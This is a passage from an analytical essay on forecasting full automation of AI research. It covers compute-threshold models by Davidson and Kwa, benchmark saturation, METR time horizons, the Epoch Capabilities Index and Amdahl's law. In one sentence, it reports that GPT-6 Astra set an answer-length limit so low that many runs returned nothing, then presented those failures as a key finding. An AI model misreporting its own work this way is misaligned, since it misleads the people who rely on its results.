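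In Davidson's model, lowering the full-automation threshold brings the forecast forward more than faster growth does, whichever change comes first. The lower threshold saves about eight years with the old growth rates and six with the new ones, while faster growth saves about five years with the old threshold and three with the new one. Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the old forecasts went wrong on growth, above all on algorithmic progress, and that their estimates of the compute requirement hardly mattered. He reports that Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch's growth figures into Davidson's model, but those figures alone give late 2034, and reaching 2030 also requires the lower threshold. Even Crox's own summary, that growth explains about half of the difference, seems to overstate growth's share slightly.

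Alexander's view is stronger if we count only mistakes that someone has observed. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on the AlexNet study and assumed a slower rate than it found, because nobody could optimise directly for a transformative task. Researchers have since measured faster progress in language models. Nobody has measured the compute requirement, so the claim that Cotra's estimate of it was too high is only as reliable as the curve Crox used to infer it.

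The two corrections also overlap. Davidson's slower rate of algorithmic progress would put the models of late 2024 at about 1.3e26 2022-FLOP instead of 1e27, and the same 2.5% share would then imply a threshold of about 3e31. Crox's "lower threshold only" run combines the slower rate with a threshold calculated from the faster one, so it probably understates how much the automation evidence alone would have changed the old forecast.

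### The calculation for late 2026

By late 2026, models could do perhaps 15–40% of AI research tasks. Suppose the share is 20%, and training the best models took between 5e26 and 1e27 physical FLOP. If algorithms became 3x more efficient each year for four years, that is equivalent to 81 times as much compute with 2022 algorithms, or between 4e28 and 8e28 2022-FLOP. Davidson's compute gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks is a factor of 10,000, so full automation would take between 4e32 and 8e32 2022-FLOP.

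| Algorithmic progress | Best models (2022-FLOP) | Threshold (2022-FLOP) | Threshold with 2026 algorithms (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x a year | 8e27–1.6e28 | 8e31–1.6e32 | 5e30–1e31 |
| 3x a year | 4e28–8e28 | 4e32–8e32 | 5e30–1e31 |
| 10x a year | 5e30–1e31 | 5e34–1e35 | 5e30–1e31 |

If algorithms improve 10x a year rather than 3x, the threshold is more than 100 times higher, and only 10 to 20 times below Davidson's 1e36. The faster rate makes today's models equivalent to much larger runs with 2022 methods, and the threshold rises by the same factor because it is always 10,000 times the models' total. The models are still 10,000 times below the threshold, and the threshold doesn't change when measured with 2026 algorithms.

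The higher threshold even corresponds to an earlier date. If physical compute grows 4x a year, developers gain four orders of magnitude of effective compute in 3.7 years when algorithms improve 3x a year, and in 2.5 years when they improve 10x. A forecaster told that the requirement is 1e35 rather than 4e32 might easily expect a later date.

Assuming very fast algorithmic progress raises the threshold in 2022-FLOP further. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about 3x to 4x a year, but *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, estimates 16x to 60x, based on how quickly the least compute needed to match an existing capability falls. At 60x a year the threshold would be above 6e37 2022-FLOP, higher than Davidson's, although the models would be exactly as close to it. 2022-FLOP is therefore a poor unit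 for comparing forecasts made in different years unless they all use the same rate.

The assumed physical compute is probably too high for many leading models. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP, which would lower every threshold in the table at least fivefold. The thresholds also depend on the share of tasks that models can do. With 3x progress, Davidson's curve gives a threshold of 1e33 to 2e33 if that share is 15%, and 3e31 to 6e31 if it is 40%.

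The calculation also mixes two sets of tasks, because the share refers to AI research tasks while Davidson's 1e36 refers to all cognitive tasks. Crox uses the research share as a stand-in for the share of all cognitive tasks, and notes that in Davidson's model research is automated a year or two before the rest. Models are unusually good at programming, so their share of all cognitive tasks is probably smaller. If that share is 5%, the curve leaves 5.4 orders of magnitude and gives a threshold of 1e34 to 2e34.

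### A much wider gap from a similar starting point

Thomas Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) provides a check on the gap. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and relates automation to effective compute with a logistic curve:

f = 1 / (1 + (E50/E)^v)

Here f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, E is the effective compute of the best model, and E50 is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of them. The parameter v describes how quickly automation rises with compute. Kwa assumes that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, and calls his parameters "basically educated guesses".

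Rearranging the curve gives the distance between two shares, f1 and f2, in orders of magnitude:

gap = (1/v) × [ln(f2/(1 − f2)) − ln(f1/(1 − f1))] / 2.303

Kwa put the share, f, at 25–50% in January 2026. Going from 35% to 99% raises ln(f/(1 − f)) from −0.62 to 4.60, a difference of 5.21, which takes between 3.4 and 9.5 orders of magnitude. David Rein, whose view Kwa notes, would put 1/v at 2.1 or more, which makes the gap at least 4.8 orders of magnitude.

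| From 35% of tasks to | 1/v = 1.5 | 1/v = 2.85 (midpoint) | 1/v = 4.2 | Davidson's curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 3.4 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 99.9% | 4.9 | 9.3 | 13.7 | 3.1 |

The compute gap between partial and 99% automation is smaller on Davidson's curve than even at the bottom of Kwa's range. If models at 4e28 to 8e28 2022-FLOP can do 35% of AI research tasks, Kwa's midpoint puts 99% automation at 1e35 to 2e35, and the whole range runs from about 1e32 to 3e38. The same observation therefore lowers the requirement to well under 1e33 on Davidson's curve but leaves it close to the old figure at Kwa's midpoint. Kwa's target is also narrower, since it covers only AI research.

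Kwa still gets a median date of 2032 because he assumes that software improves 5x a year and physical compute grows 2.6x a year, for a combined 13x a year. At that rate, 6.5 orders of magnitude take a little under six years.

Much of the disagreement is about the last few tasks. Kwa chose a curve on which AI never automates 100% of tasks, as a conservative assumption. Each step from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99% takes another 1.5 to 4.2 orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Project uses a logistic curve for coding that would level off at 105%, so AI eventually automates every task. Applied to Kwa's range, that ceiling puts full automation 2.4 to 6.7 orders of magnitude above 35%, which is closer than 99% automation is on his original curve. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

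### How the 2025 predictions turned out

In the central scenario, Crox expected models to be able to automate about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and at least 20% by the end of 2026. The estimate of 15–40% for late 2026 fits the second forecast. The first is harder to judge, because Kwa's guess for January 2026 was well above 10%, but Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1% of its research and development in February. Both figures could be right, since a model can save researchers a lot of time without leading any project.

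Some of the economic predictions also held up. Crox expected leading AI companies' revenue to rise 3–10x in 2025, and the AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about 10x a year for several years. For 2026, Crox expected companies to trust AI to produce strong first drafts of important work, which people would then refine. That fits a November test by Epoch AI, in which none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real work tasks.

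Crox was less accurate about how models would reach these capabilities. The updated simulation assumed a 2025 model would have ten times GPT-4's physical compute and algorithms ten times better, but GPT-5 probably used no more than about three times GPT-4's compute. In *METR Time Horizons*, a follow-up from early 2026, Crox concluded that ability depends less on compute than people had believed, because companies can find methods, such as reinforcement learning, that improve models a lot using a small part of the training budget.

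Crox was most wrong about acceleration, expecting partial automation to have little effect on the overall pace of AI progress in 2026 and 2027, with a sharp increase only once AI could do more than 80% of research. But METR's redacted study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models.

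If AI made progress 1.8x as fast, it may have taken over more than 20% of research. Under the 1/(1 − f) rule, which Kwa also uses, a 1.8x speed-up implies a share of 44%, and the lower estimate of 1.4x implies 24%. Accounting for the role of experiment compute would raise both figures, and accounting for tasks that AI only speeds up would lower them. At a share of 50%, Davidson's curve puts full automation only 2.3 orders of magnitude away, and the threshold falls to about 1e31 2022-FLOP.

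Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, which requires that the pace has doubled, plausibly because of AI. She says that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such acceleration would help developers cross the gap between partial and full automation sooner, but it isn't evidence that the gap is small.

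Both of Crox's extreme scenarios look wrong. AI does not do all cognitive tasks at the end of 2026, as it would in the aggressive scenario, and it has begun to speed up AI research well before the early 2030s, when this would happen in the conservative scenario. But the conservative scenario assumed both a wide gap and slow growth, so its error could come from the slow growth alone, even if the gap was right.

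### Is the gap known?

Kwa suggests estimating v by repeating measurements of AI's effect on work as models improve. A few rough measurements already exist. The speed-up is 1/(1 − f), and subtracting one gives f/(1 − f), which grows as a power of effective compute on the logistic curve. We can therefore calculate 1/v from two speed-ups measured at different times and the growth in effective compute between them.

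A survey by METR (2026) asked people how much AI increased the value of their work. Respondents retrospectively estimated 1.3x for March 2025, gave 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. For coding, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. Comparing Crox's 2.5% in late 2024 with 20% in late 2026 gives another estimate. The table assumes that effective compute grows 12x a year for the survey and coding estimates, and uses the totals above for the comparison of shares.

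| Basis | 1/v | Gap from 20% to 99% (orders of magnitude) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's estimate for coding | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 2.5% in late 2024, 20% in late 2026 | 1.6–1.9 | 4.2–5.0 |
| METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| METR's survey, forecast to March 2027 | 6.1 | 16 |

The three estimates based on the recent past are fairly close to Davidson's gap of four, and they favour the lower half of Kwa's range. With today's models at 4e28 to 8e28 2022-FLOP, they imply that automating 99% of AI research tasks would take between about 3e32 and 2e34 2022-FLOP. This is some support for a requirement below 1e36.

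It offers only limited support, because small changes in the shares greatly change the result. If models could do 1% of tasks in late 2024 and can do 40% now, they are only about two orders of magnitude from 99%. If they went from 10% to 15%, the gap is more than 20 orders of magnitude. Both pairs are within the ranges that Crox and the late-2026 evidence allow. METR also sees tentative reasons to doubt the size of the survey estimates, and its own staff, who know how often people overestimate AI's help, gave the lowest estimates.

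Now that automation has reached 20%, forecasters no longer need a weak assumption about the gap between 1% and 20%. Crox's calculation depended on a factor of 100 for that gap, which Davidson chose for convenience. With Davidson's actual best guess of at least 10,000, the models of late 2024 would have implied a threshold of about 6e33 or more instead of 2e32. Forecasters who start at 20% need to estimate only the gap from there to full automation, for which Davidson at least had direct arguments.

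### Is it smooth?

Even a correct average slope would mislead if automation comes in jumps. Crox treats one smooth curve as a reasonable approximation, because nobody knows in advance where the jumps or plateaus will be. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) provides evidence for smoothness when the training method stays the same. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, it finds that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

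However, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of four measures of ability had accelerated, mainly because of reasoning models. One can describe this acceleration as a jump in effective compute and keep the curve smooth, but only if the new method helps with all tasks about equally, which it doesn't seem to do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's set, up from an earlier expectation of about four times. The AI Futures Project has also begun to call a single scale of training compute "increasingly fraught".

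This affects the upper part of the curve most, because the AI research tasks that remain, such as choosing projects, tend to be harder to check. If those tasks need a method nobody has found, the compute they will take can't be estimated from a slope measured between 2.5% and 40%. If progress on checkable tasks carries over to them, four or five orders of magnitude could be enough. The compute needed also depends on the target. For coding alone, Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder when AI makes engineers about 20 times as productive. From his current estimate of 2x, that takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. At 12x a year, effective compute would rise by 1.9 orders of magnitude in that time, less than half of Davidson's gap for all cognitive tasks.

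## What can saturated benchmarks still tell us?

To extrapolate from today's models to full automation, a forecaster needs a measure of ability that keeps rising as training compute grows. Most benchmarks saturate too soon for this, typically within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level observed. If they are indistinguishable at a low score, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new training method may separate them again. The paper found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks.

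That count depends heavily on how they treat sampling error. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error expected from the number of questions, but they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the two models score 95% and 90% on 500 questions. The gap is 3.0 standard errors if all 500 questions are counted, which is a clear difference, but only 0.6 if the test is treated as having 22, which is too small to distinguish the models. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, though the ranking changed little. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

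### How a ceiling hides progress

Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how its capability index works, uses the logistic form:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how quickly scores rise around 50%, the score a model gets when C equals D. Epoch estimates α at 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The table uses that slope and raises capability in steps of ten points. It also shows the scores if 5% of the questions have wrong answer keys, so that even a perfect model gets 95%.

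| Capability minus difficulty | Score if all questions are sound | Score if 5% are faulty | Capability minus difficulty, as inferred from the faulty test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 47.5% | −0.5 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 84.6% | 8.1 |
| 20 | 98.5% | 93.6% | 12.8 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 13.8 |

When no questions are faulty, the three steps add 39, 9 and 1.3 percentage points. The last step is about seven questions on a 500-question test. The final column shows what a forecaster who didn't know about the faulty questions would calculate from the formula. In that column, the last ten-point gain looks like a one-point gain.

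Saturation can make the compute requirement look much too high. Suppose each ten-point step took ten times more compute. Over the last two steps, a forecaster would see a gain of 5.7 points instead of 20, and would conclude that another 30 points requires compute to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude instead of three.

Benchmark faults are common enough to matter. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or test questions leaking into training data, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. *KAIO* (2025), which introduces a set of hard Korean questions, argues that above about 80%, a gap such as 85% versus 90% probably reflects flaws in the data more than ability. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that frontier models now routinely score above 90% on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

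### What solving a test turned out to mean

Models went from solving part of METR's RE-Bench to solving nearly all of it in under three months. Five of its problems are in METR's time-horizon suite. Claude Opus 4.5 already solved one of them every time, and METR gives these success rates for the other four:

| Problem | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
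| Solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Work out a scaling law from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's damaged embedding | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic estimated that Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February, despite near-perfect results on RE-Bench, and that the share reached 26% only in August, with stronger models. In late 2024, Crox had inferred partly from RE-Bench that AI's share of AI research was 2.5%, and the near-perfect results might have suggested a far larger share. They were an early sign of automation, but a forecaster who took them to mean that it had already happened would have been at least half a year too early.

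Forecasters made the opposite mistake with SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real bugs in open-source software. In its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project projected that the best score would rise from about 64% to 85% by the end of August. The best score that month was 75%, and a commenter in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) described scores as well below the scenario's trend. Seven months later, Cotra (2026) found in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts for software engineering were already much too low.

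The missing ten points were harder to gain than they looked. On a logistic curve, going from 75% to 85% takes 1.2 times as much improvement as going from 64% to 75%. If 10% of the tasks are impossible to pass, it takes 1.7 times as much. Akhtar and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI that many of the tasks models often fail have tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly depend on whether a model saw the same software in training, which makes models look better than they are. A score in this range could therefore understate or overstate a model's ability.

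### Tests favour work that is cheap to check

Benchmark designers want tasks that a computer can score, because they have to run each one many times on many models. Developers want such tasks for reinforcement learning too, so they train models on work that resembles the tests, even if they never use the test questions.

Opus 4.6's results show how much this resemblance can matter. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Excluding the public tasks lowers the model's 50% time horizon from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. METR attributes the difference to Opus 4.6 being especially good at tasks with a number to optimise, and says a few such tasks can move the whole estimate.

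Selection of this kind makes the compute requirement look too low. Suppose half of AI research is easy to check, and a model can do 60% of that half but only 10% of the rest. It can then do 35% of the whole, but a forecaster who has only tests of checkable work will put the figure at 60%. On Davidson's curve, going from 60% to full automation takes 1.8 orders of magnitude more compute, and going from 35% takes 3.1, so the forecaster's estimate of the compute required will be about 20 times too low. The error should be smaller for an estimate that covers only coding, because much more of that work resembles the tests.

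Further training on checkable tasks can widen the difference. If the model's share of checkable work rises to 80% while its share of the rest stays at 10%, the tests will show twice as much progress as the model has made across all research.

The two biases don't cancel predictably. A ceiling mostly distorts the measured rate of progress, and only once scores are high. Selection distorts the estimate of how much work models can do, even if designers keep making the tests harder.

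### METR runs short of long tasks

Time horizons have no maximum in principle, but METR can measure one only if it has tasks that the best models fail. Until November 2026 none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval extended to 66 hours, much further above the estimate than below it. The upper limit was so high because it depends on a model's failures on long tasks, and few such tasks were left for Opus 4.6 to fail.

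Small numbers of tasks also affected earlier results. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours. The essay objects to drawing conclusions about AI timelines from just 14 tasks.

The method of fitting the curve can also produce odd results. When METR improved Opus 4.6's data by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. A logistic curve has to be fairly flat to allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks, and without those failures it could drop more steeply.

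The task lengths are uncertain. Fithian notes that METR had no usable human times for 29% of its tasks and relied on expert estimates instead. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because the lengths are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

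*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the other direction. METR times only successful human attempts, and accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Uncertainty about human times therefore affects the level of the trend far more than its slope. METR's choice of tasks affects the slope more than this uncertainty does, as its January update showed. The doubling time could also change if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

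Timing people on much longer tasks is expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. Doing this for 50 month-long tasks (160 hours each) would take 32,000 hours of expert work, or about 16 working years. METR's November update added much longer tasks, although Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in its title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Fithian had warned a month earlier that the existing relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI might not hold for longer tasks. If tasks of 50 to 500 hours are about equally hard for models, time horizons could jump tenfold with little improvement in ability.

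### How long a horizon would be enough?

Forecasters also disagree about which time horizon, if any, would indicate full automation. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do all jobs, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Cotra has suggested that consistent success on 80-hour tasks might be enough for AI to keep making progress on projects of any size.

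*METR Time Horizons* guessed in early 2026 that a horizon of about six months would probably be enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies. A much shorter horizon may have been enough. METR tentatively found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October, when the best public models had horizons of about a working week, roughly 1/25 of the six months guessed. Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons, and AI may not account for the whole acceleration. Still, this suggests that forecasters who assume useful automation requires very long horizons could overestimate the compute it needs.

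Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The project's model uses time horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. Kwa found in a note for METR that changing one parameter in that model, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

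A small change in it has a large effect. Suppose an Automated Coder needs ten more doublings, the next doubling takes four months, and effective compute grows 12x a year:

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Growth in effective compute (orders of magnitude) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% less time than the last | 26 months | 2.3 |
| The same time | 40 months | 3.6 |
| 10% more time than the last | 64 months | 5.7 |

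The compute requirement differs more than 2,000-fold between the top and bottom rows, but the data can't yet distinguish the two with much confidence. After 16 months, the faster trend would have produced about five doublings and the steady one about four, a difference no larger than the error in many individual measurements.

Some early evidence went against a rapidly accelerating trend. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the trend in *AI 2027* implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 had reached only a little over an hour by February 2026. But Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the parameter, and thinks that directly measuring how much AI speeds up people's work would constrain forecasts better.

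### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way to compare models when scores have reached a test's ceiling is to link easy tests to hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. If several models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. Epoch can then compare a 2023 model that took only the old test with a 2026 model that took only the new one.

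Epoch estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using the logistic formula above. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1.

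Using one scale is reasonable because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

The index is built without assumptions about compute, yet Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They estimated the slope from models of different sizes in three of Meta's Llama families. When that slope is converted to the current scale using the two reference models, ten times more compute corresponds to about 10 ECI points, or 7 to 14 depending on the Llama family and the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 is therefore equivalent to the gain from about 40 times more compute with unchanged methods.

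The slope determines how much of past progress to attribute to algorithms, and it is uncertain partly because so few model families had enough data. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but estimates for individual families range from fourfold to twentyfold, and the full range is no gain to fiftyfold.

The straight line is good evidence that more compute still improves models after individual tests saturate. Turning it into a requirement takes one more number, the ECI score at which a model could fully automate AI research, and nobody knows it. If today's best models are at 4e28 to 8e28 2022-FLOP, a threshold of 180 would put the requirement at about 1e30 to 2e30. A threshold of 220 would put it at 1e34 to 2e34. The score is probably higher than any model has reached so far, since even the two models that top the index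 fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Lewis (2026) objects more generally in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, the way degrees Celsius do for temperature. A ten-point gain in ECI always multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but only because Epoch's formula assumes this. The same gain might let models automate 2% more of AI research at one level and 30% more at another. A straight-line trend in ECI therefore doesn't imply that automation will rise steadily with compute.

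The index agrees well with METR's measurements. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula relating capability to time horizons for models released up to 2025. For Astra's score of 166, the formula predicts a horizon of 22 to 36 hours, close to the working week that METR reported a year later. This agreement makes it less likely that either trend results only from one group's methods. But both groups rely largely on coding, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, so both could overestimate how much of the remaining research AI can do.

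## How should uneven abilities count?

Recent results fit poorly with a single compute requirement, which assumes that ability is one quantity that grows with training compute. In late 2026, AI systems proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for years, but none could do the everyday work of a small research organisation to the standard it expects of its staff.

### Proofs and office work

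One of the theorems concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists have used for half a century to describe, among other things, the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Nobody had shown that its equations define a mathematically consistent theory in which the lightest particle must have mass. OpenAI's AI produced a 1,147-page proof. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

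The other result is about the limits of quantum computers. Roughly, if a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question after reading only a little of its input, an ordinary computer can answer it for almost all inputs without reading exponentially more. The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved this 2008 conjecture using an unreleased Anthropic model. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that the start-up's system had the proof by the third day.

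Epoch AI tested models on much more ordinary work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but no model met the employee standard on any task.

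A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every October result. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but designed a cluttered graphic where a human designer made a simple chart.

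Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. The finding that no model passed any task therefore makes AI look slightly less useful than it is.

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on real projects from freelance websites, in fields including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and product design. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic reported 41.3%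 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

| Model | Projects done at least as well as the professional |
| --- | --- |
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models explain only part of the rise. By the time it tested Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft the way a demanding client would. It set a spending limit of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

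The index also shows that a task's length can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Agents were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. They needed only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A forecaster can't use METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, to predict when AI will be able to do this wider range of work.

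Abilities differ less between fields where a computer can check the answers. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on a mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and 164 on a software engineering version. If ten points correspond to ten times more compute, as on the general index, this six-point difference corresponds to about four times more compute. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 also score roughly the same on the general index, although they differ by 17 points on Epoch's own work.

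### The hardest task sets the requirement

On Davidson's curve, a model with enough compute for a hard task can also do all the easier ones, so the requirement for automating everything is the largest of the individual thresholds:

R = max(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ)

Suppose the typical task needs 1e31 FLOP, and the thresholds follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The expected threshold of the hardest task depends on how many tasks the target includes:

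| Number of separate tasks | Compute for 90% of tasks (FLOP) | Compute for the hardest task (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | about 8e32 | 2e33 |
| 100 | about 8e32 | 6e34 |
| 1,000 | about 8e32 | 7e35 |
| 10,000 | about 8e32 | 6e36 |

Adding more tasks hardly changes the compute needed for 90% of them, but it raises the requirement for all of them by more than three orders of magnitude. With less unevenness (a standard deviation of 0.75), the hardest of 100 tasks would need only about 8e32 FLOP. These numbers are invented, and real thresholds are not independent, since the same missing skill can hold back many tasks. But if AI must do every task, the compute needed depends on the hardest one, and average benchmark performance is weak evidence about that.

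Averaging scores can also hide a weak spot. A model that scores 90%, 90% and 10% in three areas has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If a job needs all three, the 10% may matter most. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' post cites a similar calculation, in which GPT-5's score across ten cognitive areas falls from 57% to about 24% under a method that penalises uneven results.

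A target that covers only AI research leaves out many of the tasks that are hard for AI. A model that can't transcribe music could still automate the work of an AI company. Uneven abilities still matter, though, because some AI research tasks are also hard for AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that agents asked to invent a training technique achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a technique that people had recently discovered.

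### How much does the unfinished part matter?

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed for computers that share work among several processors, gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and k is how many times faster AI does that share. If AI is infinitely fast, the formula becomes the 1/(1 − s) rule that Kwa uses.

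| Share automated | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26% | 1.31x | 1.35x | 1.35x |
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

The 26% row uses Anthropic's estimate of the share of work that Claude led in August. Speeding up that share alone could make the whole at most 1.35x faster. Raising the share from 90% to 99% makes the maximum speed-up ten times larger, because it cuts the remaining human work to a tenth.

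The column for AI that is ten times faster also applies to AI that works instantly but needs checking, if people spend six minutes reviewing what used to take them an hour. At 99% automation, this checking reduces the maximum speed-up from 100x to 9.2x, so reliability matters most once AI can do nearly all the work.

A forecaster who needs only a tenfold speed-up can set the target near 90% of tasks automated, if AI is fast and needs little checking. Going from 90% to 99% takes only about 2.5 times more effective compute on Davidson's curve, but about 1,000 times more at the midpoint of Kwa's range. The lower target therefore greatly reduces the compute estimate only for forecasters who think the hardest tasks are much harder than the rest.

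Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. If they instead did more of the tasks that AI speeds up, for example by running a hundred experiments rather than thinking hard about which one to run, the speed-up could exceed the limit in the table. In AI research, however, the extra experiments would use computing power that the company also needs for training.

### Will the weak spots close?

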